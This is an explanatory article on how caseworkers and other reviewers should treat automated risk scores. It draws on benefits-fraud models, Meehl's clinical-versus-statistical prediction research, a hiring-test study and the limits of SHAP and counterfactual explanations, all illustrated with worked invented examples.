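# Human review of automated scores: what the reviewer should see and whether explaining the score is enough

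## Scores, explanations, evidence and reasons

In human review of automated scores, a model assigns a numerical score to a case and a person then decides what to do about it. The score usually estimates the probability that something is true, such as that a borrower will default, that a scan shows a tumour, or that a benefit claim contains a mistake. The person can follow the score or depart from it. Whether this works as a check on the model depends a good deal on what the person can see.

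An automated score may apply to a person, a document or an AI system's own output. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, describes a model in Rotterdam that turned 315 inputs about each welfare recipient, from age and language skills to caseworkers' subjective assessments, into a risk score between 0 and 1. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores messages from benefit claimants. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* explains that software searches each message for certain words and phrases, applies a weight to each, and flags the message as urgent if the result passes a chosen level. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that such systems display a confidence score with every output, which measures how certain or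 reliable that output is.

Benefits offices are a good running example because they use scores on a large scale and the stakes for claimants are easy to see. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that US states, which face federal penalties for payment errors, are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to find mistakes in food-stamp applications before benefits are paid.

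### A claim with a score of 0.71

Take an invented office that scores each claim for the probability that it contains an error. Its formula is:

log-odds = −2.0 + 1.2 (recent change of address) + 0.9 (late income report) + 0.8 (three or more employers)

Each term in brackets counts only if it is true of the claimant. Odds are the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error, so a probability of 0.75 is odds of 3 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Statisticians like this scale because they can add factors together on it, and any sum converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

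A claimant to whom all three factors apply has log-odds of −2.0 + 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 0.9. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power 0.9 gives odds of about 2.46 to 1. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds, 2.46 / 3.46, gives a probability of 0.71. A claimant with none of the factors has log-odds of −2.0, which is a probability of 0.12. Each factor adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, but how much it changes the probability depends on which other factors apply. A late income report on its own raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.25, while for a claim that already has the other two factors it raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.71.

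Real formulas can be just as simple. *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, Couturier's written question to the French government, describes the family-benefits agency's model as a list of coefficients between −0.81 and +0.89, which the agency adds into a raw score and converts into a risk score from 0 to 1. The agency (CAF) pays 13.8 million households a month, according to its *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026*, and uses the risk score to target some of the checks its staff carry out.

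The invented office flags any claim that scores 0.6 or above. This threshold is a policy choice. Under this formula, any two factors together score at most 0.52, so the office flags only claims with all three. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would add people who had moved house and had just one of the other factors. The office would catch more errors but also review more correct claims. The second effect also occurs in practice. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group cited in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, found that only 21 per cent of DWP's targeted reviews identify a payment error.

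Some offices select cases by rank instead. Rotterdam selected the top 10 per cent of its list for investigation. In France, inspectors' software lists files in descending order of score, and the great majority of the files inspectors check are in the top 5 per cent, according to minutes of an ethics committee meeting published by CAF. Selecting by rank fixes the number of reviews in advance, whatever the probability at the cutoff.

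A score can be read as a probability only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 70 in 100 of the claims it scores at 0.7 contain an error. An office can test this by investigating a batch of claims and counting the errors. A calibrated model can still be uninformative. If it gave every claim the office's average error rate, it would pass the test without separating the claims that contain errors from those that don't. Even a good calibrated score describes a group. If 100 claims have a score of 0.71, about 71 contain an error and about 29 do not. Every flagged claim in this office has exactly that score, so a reviewer needs other information to tell which claims contain errors.

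### What the caseworker can see

A caseworker opens one of these claims and has to decide whether to stop payment. The simplest screen would show her only "0.71, flagged". If the office has tested the model, she knows how likely such a flag is to be correct, but she knows nothing about this particular claimant.

The office could add an explanation of the score, an account of why the model produced this number for this case. Here that would be the three factors with their weights. Two common forms of explanation are attributions, which divide a score among its inputs, and counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to differ for the result to change. The explanation can appear with or without the number. An accurate explanation doesn't show that the claim is wrong, because many people move house, send a form in late and work three jobs without misstating their income. It gives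 the caseworker a list of inputs to check, but she needs other evidence, such as payroll records, to check them. If those records show that the "three employers" are one employment agency trading under three names, the last factor no longer applies, the log-odds drop to 0.1, the score drops to 0.52 and the flag disappears.

Evidence is material about the case itself, such as payroll records, payslips, bank statements or a tenancy agreement. The reviewer can check it without trusting the model, and an office can show it without showing a score. DWP does something close to this. New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can request an advance to support them until their first payment, and a model estimates the probability that each request is fraudulent. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the tool, high-risk requests go to an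 employee who reviews "all available and relevant information". The employee sees no risk rating and does not learn that a model made the referral. DWP also mixes in requests from a control group, so the employee can infer little from a referral alone. The department presents these measures as a guard against human bias.

Reasons are the considerations that would justify the decision to the person it affects, for instance: "Your March payslips come to £1,400, you declared £900, and the rules allow us to suspend payment while we recalculate." This justification does not need a score. Evidence does not always supply a reason for the decision, since payslips might prove an error of only £4, which would hardly justify stopping someone's whole income. An office can also give reasons without evidence, because it could send the same statement about the March payslips without anyone having looked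 at them.

Official guidance tends not to distinguish between scores, explanations, evidence and reasons. The EDPS checklist, under the heading of explainability, calls for confidence scores, for plain-language summaries of the system's logic or of the reasoning for each decision, and for decisions that staff can trace back to their grounds. These are, respectively, a score, an explanation and something close to reasons. None of the items under that heading calls for the documents in the case.

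### Following the score and overriding it

An override is a decision that differs from the one the score indicates, which here means paying a flagged claim. Reviewers need the authority to do this as well as the information. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019. Employment advisers were formally allowed to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so.

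When a reviewer can realistically override the score, a flagged claim has four possible outcomes. The numbers below are invented and cover 100 claims, each with a score of 0.71.

| | Model right (the claim contains an error) | Model wrong (the claim is correct) |
|---|---|---|
| **Caseworker follows** (stops payment) | Correct stop: 65 | Overreliance: 15 |
| **Caseworker overrides** (keeps paying) | Underreliance: 6 | Correct override: 14 |

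Overreliance is following the model when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces both ideas to Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote about the misuse and disuse of automation in 1997.

This caseworker gets 79 claims right, against 71 if she had followed every flag, because she made 14 good overrides and 6 bad ones. Complementary performance means that a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone, so to show it we also need to know how many claims she would have got right without seeing the score. If that number is 75, she and the model have achieved it, but if it is 82, seeing the score has made her less accurate.

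The caseworker's override rate is a poor guide to whether her review improves decisions. A colleague who also overrode 20 of the 100 flags, but picked them at random, would correct only about 6 wrong flags and finish with about 63 right decisions, compared with 71 for the model alone. A very low override rate is slightly more informative. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. That could reflect an excellent tool, but in the benefits office, where 29 flags in 100 are wrong, caseworkers who followed 95 of them would stop payment on at least 24 correct claims.

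Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output and search less for information against it, is one cause of such a pattern. In the table, it moves claims from the bottom row to the top in both columns, which reduces underreliance but increases overreliance. It does most harm where the model is often wrong. In a 2023 experiment published in the journal *Radiology* and summarised by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI-suggested ratings. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists.

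The table leaves out what the caseworker would have decided unaided, so it attributes to the score mistakes she would have made anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a stricter scheme from Schemmer and colleagues, which counts overreliance only when a person starts with the right answer and then switches to the model's wrong one. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) applied similar definitions to teams answering questions with help from two AI systems. The teams missed 3.9 per cent of their chances to take correct advice, and bad advice misled them in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had started with the right answer. The rate at which they were misled rose above 10 per cent when both systems gave the same wrong answer.

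Overreliance and underreliance also rarely do equal harm. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that a health worker who rejects a chatbot's correct answer falls back on her training and her supervisors, whereas one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. That holds only where the fallback is decent. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the opposite case of a doctor who dismisses an accurate diagnosis and loses a patient. At the benefits office, overreliance leaves someone without money he is entitled to, and underreliance leads the office to pay out money it may later try to recover.

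The hardest practical problem is filling in the columns, because somebody has to establish whether the model was right, and often only the reviewer has looked at the case. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment with the same title as the public record, counts a referral as correct if the human decision-maker then refused payment. This measure can't detect overreliance, because it treats every refusal as confirmation that the model was right. DWP reduces the problem by hiding the risk rating from employees, so they cannot simply defer to it. This makes the department's finding that the model is about three times as effective at identifying risk as a random control group more credible, but the finding still rests on the employees' judgement and not on an independent check of who was committing fraud.

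### Before the decision and after the complaint

Review can happen before or after a decision takes effect. A caseworker who opens a flagged claim while it is still being paid is reviewing before. The EDPS considers this the most important time for review, because a person can still intervene before anyone is harmed. DWP's advances model works this way. Employees review requests before payment, and the median delay for those they approve is one day. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that, over three years, employees refused about 7,000 of the requests the model had identified as high-risk.

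The other moment comes after the office has stopped a payment and the claimant complains. A second official then reviews the case with the claimant's own account and any documents he has sent, which the first caseworker didn't have. She also sees her colleague's decision as well as the score, so there are two verdicts she might defer to. She sees only the cases of people who complained. A claimant who has been told only "0.71" will struggle to know what to send her, while one who has been told that his March payslips don't match his declaration knows which payslips to find. Neither official sees claims that score below the threshold, so an error in a claim scored 0.52 goes through unless the office also samples claims at random.

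There are five competing views on what all these people need. Defenders of the tested score think that if the office has checked the model's record, the caseworker can rely on the score, and that showing her more may only lead to bad overrides. Those who want the score explained reply that nobody can responsibly accept or reject a number without knowing what produced it. Others would show the caseworker the payslips instead of a score, because she can check those herself, unlike a probability. A fourth group thinks the office owes the claimant reasons he can understand and contest, however accurate the model is. Sceptics think case-by-case review catches too few mistakes whatever the reviewer sees, and would rely instead on testing, auditing and limits on where offices may use scores.

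## The view that a tested score is enough

Defenders of the tested score would show the caseworker 0.71, the model's track record and very little else, and they would make it hard for her to depart from the number. That can sound like a plan for saving staff time, but it rests on seventy years of research into how well experts predict things. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Given the same information about a case, a simple statistical rule usually predicts as well as an expert, or better.
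2. Experts who are free to override such a rule do so too often, and on balance their overrides make decisions worse.
3. A record of correct predictions is a better ground for relying on a score than a story about how the model works.

On this view, an office should show reviewers a well-tested score with its record, leave out the explanation, and allow overrides only in rare, clear cases.

Someone can accept all this and still think that explanations are accurate. They worry that an accurate explanation gives the caseworker more to disagree with, and that most of her disagreements will be mistakes.

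### Rules against experts

The research goes back to Paul Meehl, an American psychologist whose 1954 book compared two ways of making a prediction. In clinical prediction a person weighs the information in her head, while in statistical prediction a formula or table combines it. For example, *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes the parole system in Pennsylvania, where the board considers prisoners with maximum terms of two years or more once they have served half the maximum. A board member who reads the file and forms a view of the prisoner is predicting clinically. A clerk who adds up points for age and past convictions, then looks up how often people with that total reoffended, is predicting statistically.

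*Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (Pollock) describes a study from Meehl's book in which counsellors and a clerk each predicted the grades of 162 university freshmen. The clerk put two numbers per student into an equation, and the counsellors did no better. Meehl found about 20 such comparisons, and in every one the statistical method did at least as well as the expert.

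Later reviews are much larger. Pollock quotes a preface to a reprint of the book, in which Meehl cites a 2000 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Grove and colleagues. It covered 136 studies from many fields, and no more than 5 per cent favoured the expert. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) pooled 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners and found statistical methods "somewhat" more accurate. So the advantage is consistent but not enormous. Defenders count equal accuracy in the formula's favour, which is reasonable because a formula costs almost nothing to run.

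Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that formulas beat clinical intuition even when nobody has optimised their weights, at least where the task is to predict one number from others. The invented benefits office shows why this is plausible. Suppose it replaced its three weights (1.2, 0.9 and 0.8) with 1 each. Claims with none, one, two or three of the factors would then score 0.12, 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73. With the threshold at 0.6, the office would flag the same claims as before.

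The most likely reason experts do worse than such a crude formula is that people are good at collecting information but bad at combining it. A formula always gives the same answer to the same inputs, whereas a caseworker may give a late form more weight on a Friday afternoon, or after a bad case the week before. The philosophers Bishop and Trout think experts would sometimes do better to hand over their whole caseload to a formula simple enough for a bright child to work out.

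Some psychologists of Meehl's day thought the entire approach confused. Gordon Allport called it a "fatal non-sequitur" to go from "80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend" to "this delinquent has an 80 per cent chance of reoffending", because each person has his own history. He was right that the percentage describes a group. But a board has to decide hundreds of cases, and if it can't tell which delinquents won't reoffend, it will make the fewest mistakes by going by the percentage.

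A more serious limit is that the comparisons cover only judgments made "given the same information". A caseworker with payslips in front of her knows things that a formula with three inputs does not, and the comparisons don't measure how much the payslips help. Whether reviewers in the field use such knowledge well is a separate empirical question. The defenders answer that extra knowledge helps only if people can tell when it matters, and they doubt that people can.

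### The broken leg

In Meehl's example, a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. You know that he broke his leg this morning, so you should obviously ignore the formula.

The broken-leg case is easy because the fact needs no interpretation, all but settles the question, and was not among the formula's inputs. Meehl thought that mental health professionals very rarely have anything comparable. They usually have an impression from an interview or an unusual detail in the patient's history, which feels as decisive as a broken leg but is far less reliable. Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in a 1989 article in *Science* that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber the right ones. They added that clinicians might gain an advantage if they overrode the formula more sparingly,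 but that nobody had studied this properly.

In the benefits office, a note showing that an auditor checked this claim line by line last week and found it correct would count as a broken leg. "He sounded honest on the phone" would not. "She keeps very tidy records" probably would not either, although a caseworker could easily persuade herself that it did. The caseworker also rarely finds out when she is wrong, because the office may never look at a claim again once she has cleared it.

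Correcting an input, as when the "three employers" turn out to be one agency, is different from overriding the score, and no defender of scores should object to it. This somewhat complicates the proposal to hide the explanation, because a reviewer who sees only "0.71" doesn't know which inputs to check. The office could avoid this problem by asking her to verify the inputs without showing her their weights.

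### Managers who overruled a hiring test

The best field evidence that people override scores too often comes from hiring. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms adopted an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the colour and were encouraged to use it, but they could still hire whomever they liked.

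Introducing the test led to new hires staying about 25 per cent longer, in a line of work where the median employee left after 99 days. The economists then looked at what they called exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one from the same pool went without a job. Across 445 managers, exceptions averaged 22 per cent of the maximum possible, and some managers made far more than others. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6 per cent less time, even compared with managers at the same location who faced similar applicants. This is the opposite of what one would expect if managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful.

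Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people, which might have explained why they accepted workers who left sooner. The data on output per hour covered about a quarter of the workers. They also followed applicants who were passed over one month and hired later. Greens passed over for a red stayed roughly 14 per cent longer than the reds chosen ahead of them, and yellows roughly 12 per cent longer. For greens passed over for a yellow, the difference was only 4 per cent, and the estimate was too noisy to rely on much.

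This was not an experiment, and the data did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow because every green had turned him down looks like he made an exception. The result held when the economists kept only pools with at least as many greens as vacancies, where this is less likely. The jobs were also simple and solitary, and the economists suggest that a manager's private knowledge may be worth more in skilled work.

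The results support limiting the managers who overrule the test most, and Hoffman and colleagues mention a cap on exceptions as one option. They don't show that firms should ban exceptions altogether, because nobody tested a ban. Managers were free to overrule the test when the 25 per cent improvement occurred, so imperfect managers shown only a colour still did better than managers had done before.

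### How good an override has to be

If the caseworker follows every flag on 100 claims scored 0.71, she makes 29 mistakes. Her overrides help only if they reduce that number.

Now suppose she clears 20 of the 100, and k of those 20 really are correct. She still stops payment on 29 − k correct claims, and she has wrongly cleared 20 − k claims that contain errors. Her mistakes are:

(29 − k) + (20 − k) = 49 − 2k

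This is below 29 only if k is more than 10, so more than half of her 20 overrides have to be right. Picking at random would get only about 6 right.

A claim scored 0.71 has odds of 29 to 71 of being correct. To bring those odds to even, she needs a fact that is about 2.4 times as common among correct claims as among claims with errors (71 divided by 29). For a claim scored 0.9, the fact would have to be nine times as common. The auditor's note easily meets this standard, but a pleasant telephone manner probably doesn't.

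In a benefits office, one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, which the comparison so far leaves out. Let c be the harm of stopping a correct claim divided by the harm of paying one with an error. Each right override then prevents c units of harm and each wrong one adds 1, so 20 overrides, k of them right, help only if k is greater than 20 / (1 + c). By the same reasoning, the office should stop payment when the score is above c / (1 + c).

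| Harm of stopping a correct claim, compared with paying one with an error | Right overrides needed out of 20 | Score above which to stop payment |
|---|---|---|
| Half as bad | 14 | 0.33 |
| Equally bad | 11 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 times as bad | 9 | 0.60 |
| Three times as bad | 6 | 0.75 |

In the bottom row, where stopping a correct claim is three times as bad, even random overriding gets close to 6 right and does slightly better than following every flag. This means that 0.71 is too low a score to justify stopping anyone's payment, and that the office should raise its threshold to 0.75. It doesn't show that the caseworker has good judgement. Defenders of the tested score would say the same about many complaints that a model is too harsh. If the office has misjudged how bad each kind of mistake is, it should change the threshold openly and for everyone, instead of letting each caseworker make exceptions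 when she feels like it.

### Aspirin and lithium

In 2019, the philosopher Alex London used medicine as his example to argue against the common view that nobody should act on a score without knowing where it came from, however accurate it has been.

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they relied on evidence that patients got better. London also points out how badly doctors have done when they trusted a theory of the mechanism instead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing as much of the breast as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Researchers hoped that large doses of beta-carotene would protect people at high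 risk of lung cancer, but had to stop a trial early because those who took it were developing cancer and dying more often.

London thinks explanations of a model's output can mislead in the same way. One hospital model associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance that the patient would be readmitted. Knowing this helps a doctor understand the model, but not keep the patient out of hospital. Similarly, a caseworker who sees "recent change of address" on every flagged claim might start to treat moving house as suspicious in itself. London argues that when causal knowledge is this incomplete, choosing a less accurate model because people can follow it leads to more deaths.

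The argument is strong, but the comparison with drugs makes the scores look better than they are. Aspirin is the same compound in every packet, and human bodies change slowly, so a good trial stays informative for decades. A model trained on last year's claims has to work on this year's claimants, under this year's rules. A doctor can also see whether the patient's headache has gone. A patient can refuse the aspirin, but a claimant can't refuse the score, which is partly why there is a separate demand that the office give him reasons.

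London's own conditions are also demanding. He would restrict a model to the exact task it was tested on, run trials that compare it with existing practice on outcomes people care about, and keep auditing it after deployment. The untested systems that US states are buying to find errors in food-stamp applications would not meet the first condition.

### What the caseworker would see

A score with no record behind it gets no support from any of this, so the screen has to show the record too. Suppose the invented office has tested its formula on 1,000 claims, of which 200 contained an error, and that the formula flagged 100. Next to the score, the caseworker would see something like this:

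- Probability that this claim contains an error: 0.71.
- Base rate: 20 in 100 of all claims contain an error.
- Error rates at the threshold of 0.6: 29 of the 100 flagged claims were correct, and the formula missed 129 of the 200 claims with errors.
- Tested on: 1,000 claims from employees at this office, last spring.
- Warning: this claimant is self-employed, and the test included no self-employed people.

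From the base rate, she can see that this claim is three and a half times as likely as average to contain an error, which she could not learn from "0.71" alone. She also needs the size of the test, because with only 100 flagged claims the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 62 to 80 in 100. The warning is the most useful line because it is the closest thing to an automatic broken-leg detector. She can see from it that the record she is relying on comes from other sorts of people, so her own judgement should count for more here.

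### When the record misleads

A score's track record describes past claims, and it can stop being accurate when conditions change. Suppose the office brings its reporting deadline forward by a week, so that many honest claimants now report their income late. The score then flags more correct claims, and only 50 of every 100 flagged claims contain an error. The screen still shows 0.71. A caseworker who follows every flag now makes 50 mistakes per 100 flagged claims instead of 29, and a stricter limit on overrides lets her correct fewer of them. The office can easily find this kind of change, called drift, by independently checking 100 flagged claims, which would show a fall from 71 errors to 50, far more than chance would produce. But the checkers have to establish the facts for themselves. An office that counts every stopped payment as a correct flag, much as DWP's assessment counts refused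 advances, could miss the change completely.

Testing is less help when the model predicts the wrong thing. In a case that London discusses, a neural network ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. They were, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who could safely go home would have put these patients in danger. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues took this as a reason to prefer a somewhat less accurate model whose weights they could read and adjust. London replies that the network did predict who would die under normal care, and that the fault would lie in using it for a different decision. He is right, but somebody still had to notice the difference, and a test of predictive accuracy would not have revealed it. A trial of the actual decision might have, but only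 after patients had come to harm, and inspecting the model takes far less effort. This seems a decisive reason for the people who build and approve a model to examine how it works, though it is a much weaker reason to explain each score to each caseworker.

The benefits office has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its formula predicts whether a claim contains an error, and a £4 error counts as much as a £400 one. The score could be perfectly calibrated and still be a poor guide to whose payment to stop.

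Calibration can also hold on average but fail for a particular group. Suppose 40 of the 100 flagged claims come from agency workers, whose one employer can look like several. Only 16 of those 40 claims contain an error, compared with 55 of the other 60. The total is still 71, so the formula passes its test. A caseworker who cleared every agency worker would be right 24 times and wrong 16 times. Overriding 40 claims in 100 would look excessive by any standard in this section, but it would reduce the total number of mistakes from 29 to 21.

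The defenders propose testing the formula separately for agency workers and adding a factor for them. That works once somebody has thought of agency workers and the office has checked enough of their claims. If a group makes up one flagged claim in 100, the office would have to check thousands of flagged claims to get a usable figure. Until then, the caseworker who keeps opening the payslips is the only person likely to notice the pattern, so even an office that limits overrides should record her override requests and have someone read them.

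## The view that the score must be explained

Suppose the caseworker has only the score of 0.71 and the formula's track record, and she sees in the file that the claimant moved house last month. She might treat the move as a further reason for suspicion and so count it twice, because the formula has already counted it. Or she might find a note from his employer admitting that it sent his payslip late, which is why he reported his income late. She should then think of him as less risky than 0.71 if the late report raised his score, but she can't tell from the score alone whether it did, and if it didn't, the note changes nothing.

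Cases like these are the best argument for explaining scores. Meehl advised overriding a formula only for a decisive fact that was not among its inputs, such as a broken leg. A reviewer can't follow that advice without knowing what the inputs were. She will either accept every score, so her review changes nothing, or override some on a hunch.

Most specialists seem to agree that the score must be explained. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability* reports that 77 per cent of a panel of academics and practitioners, assembled with Boston Consulting Group, disagreed with the statement "Effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability in AI systems". Yan Chow of the software company Automation Anywhere argued that when a system and its overseer disagree and nobody can see the system's reasoning, human intuition is set against a black box and neither side can learn from the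 other. Several panellists feared that overseers without explanations would rubber-stamp the system's decisions.

This was a poll of opinions on a broad statement. Rainer Hoffmann of the energy company EnBW pointed out that explanations also help developers debug systems and regulators check compliance. Someone could vote against the statement for those reasons and still think that the caseworker is better off seeing only the score. Whether an explanation helps her depends partly on its kind, because different kinds give different answers about the same claim.

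### Dividing the score among the inputs

An attribution gives each input a share of the score. A popular way to calculate the shares is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses the Shapley value as the basis for SHAP, a general method for explaining models.

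To find the share of the late income report, start with a claimant who has none of the three factors and scores 0.12. Add the factors one at a time until the score reaches 0.71, and note how much it rises when the late report goes in. Then do the same for every possible order:

- In two of the six orders the late report goes in first, and raises the score by 0.13.
- In one order it goes in after the change of address alone, and raises the score by 0.21.
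- In one order it goes in after the three employers alone, and raises the score by 0.19.
- In the remaining two orders it goes in last, and raises the score by 0.21.

The average of the six is 0.18, which is the Shapley value of the late report. The same procedure gives 0.25 for the change of address and 0.16 for the three employers. These values add up to 0.59, the difference between 0.12 and 0.71.

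Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that add up shares, only this one meets three conditions. The shares add up to the score, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls if the model is revised so that the input matters more. The proof does not show that a claimant with none of the factors, used here as the starting point, is the right one.

It is easier to see how much this matters in log-odds, where the order makes no difference because each factor always adds the same amount. Lundberg and Lee give a short formula for this situation:

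contribution = weight × (this claimant's value − average value in the comparison group)

The value is 1 if the factor applies to the claimant and 0 if not, so the average is the share of the comparison group to whom it applies. Suppose 20 per cent of all claimants have recently changed address, 30 per cent have reported income late and 25 per cent have three or more employers. The change of address then contributes 1.2 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.96, the late report 0.63 and the employers 0.60. The average claimant has log-odds of −1.29, and adding the three contributions gives 0.9, which corresponds to a score of 0.71.

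The office could instead compare him with the claimants caseworkers picked for review by hand before they had a formula. Of those claimants, 70 per cent had the first factor, 50 per cent had the second and 90 per cent had the third. It could also compare him with people who only just avoided a flag, or with everyone else the formula has flagged.

| Compared with | Change of address | Late income report | Three or more employers | Main reason |
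|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claimants | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.60 | Change of address |
| Claimants once picked by hand | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.08 | Late income report |
| Claimants just below the threshold | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | Three or more employers |
| Other flagged claimants | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

The score is 0.71 and the formula is the same in every row, but each of the three factors is the main reason in at least one row. The third row's result depends on the highest score without a flag, 0.52, which belongs to people who have moved house and reported late but don't have three employers. Every value in the last row is zero because this office flags only claims with all three factors, so the formula doesn't distinguish this claimant from the others in the caseworker's pile.

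All of these rows are correct, but each answers a different question, such as "why does he score higher than most people?" or "why did he get a flag when the man at 0.52 didn't?" *The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that whoever produces an attribution should therefore choose the comparison group openly, rather than leave it as a technical setting that few people look at. It also points out that an input can count against someone relative to one group and in his favour relative to another. If a formula used the number of weeks a report was late, a three-week delay would raise a claimant's score compared with people who averaged one week and lower it compared with people who averaged five.

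*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) argues more generally that Shapley's method gives a unique answer only after someone decides what it means for an input to be absent. For example, a program could replace a missing employer count with the average for all claimants, or with the average for people who resemble this claimant in other ways. When inputs are correlated, these two choices can give quite different attributions.

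The way an office stores its data can change the explanation for a score. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives the example of Ann, a 30-year-old whom a model turns down. When the data contain exact ages, the main reason in the explanation is her age, because 30 is unusually young in that dataset. The model still turns her down when the data record only that she is under 50, which is typical, but the main reason becomes her education.

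### From a ranking to a reason code

Few claimants want an explanation in log-odds, so organisations often turn attributions into reason codes. They rank the inputs by how much each counted against the person, take the top few and replace each with a stock phrase. Lenders in the United States have done this for decades because they must give applicants reasons for refusing credit.

*Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), accepts several methods for choosing the phrases. A lender may choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of applicants whose total score was at or just above the passing mark. It may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

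These two methods correspond to the first and third rows of the table. If the benefits office used them, its letter to the same man could truthfully say "recent change of address" or "number of employers", depending on the method. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and that a lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted. For example, a notice can say "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

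*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) explains why the parts of an attribution would add up exactly to the score whether or not the attribution is right. The sum shows that the method has accounted for the whole difference between an applicant and the comparison group, but not that the group is a sensible choice. It also doesn't determine which phrase the explanation should use. If the method treats all of an applicant's credit card data as one block, a large share for that block could mean that his balance is high, that his limit is low, or that he has used most of his limit.

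The ranking can also be unstable. In a case study of credit-card defaults in Taiwan, *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found that the importance rankings of some variables varied a lot, and warned lenders against relying on those variables in refusal notices. The study covered one dataset and one type of model, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. A lender could test its own model by refitting it on slightly different samples of past cases and checking whether the same applicants still get the same reasons.

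### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation tells people what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way, without dividing the score among the inputs. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. The method also works when a supplier keeps its model secret, because an office can find a counterfactual by changing the inputs and running the model again, without seeing its weights.

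For the claimant at 0.71, the office can remove one factor at a time:

- Without the change of address he would have scored 0.43.
- Without the late income report he would have scored 0.50.
- With fewer than three employers he would have scored 0.52.

All three are below 0.6, so there are three true answers to "why was this claim flagged?", and the office has to choose which to give. The late report is the most useful answer for the claimant, because he can send his next form in on time but can't undo his house move. The full list is better for the caseworker, because it shows that the flag depends on all three inputs and would disappear if any one of them were wrong.

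A counterfactual depends on the threshold as well as the formula. If the office lowered the threshold to 0.5, the claimant would still be flagged without the late report or without the third employer, and only removing the change of address would cancel the flag. The policy change would reduce the number of true counterfactuals from three to one without changing anyone's score. An attribution that compared him with all claimants would also stay the same, so a caseworker who saw only the attribution wouldn't know that correcting the late report or the employer count would no longer cancel the flag.

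These explanations are also easy to mistake for predictions about the world. "With fewer than three employers he would have scored 0.52" describes what the formula does when one input changes and the others stay the same. If he actually gave up a job, other inputs might change too. He might have less paperwork and report on time, which would lower the score further, or he might have to move somewhere cheaper.

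### Explanations that disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They usually meant that the methods picked different top inputs, ranked them differently, or disagreed about whether an input had counted for or against someone.

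Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on several models and datasets. Two of the methods, LIME and a version of SHAP, alter a case and measure how the model's output changes. The other four use gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input. For a neural network that rated criminal defendants as high or low risk from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where every word is an input. On images, though, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.9.

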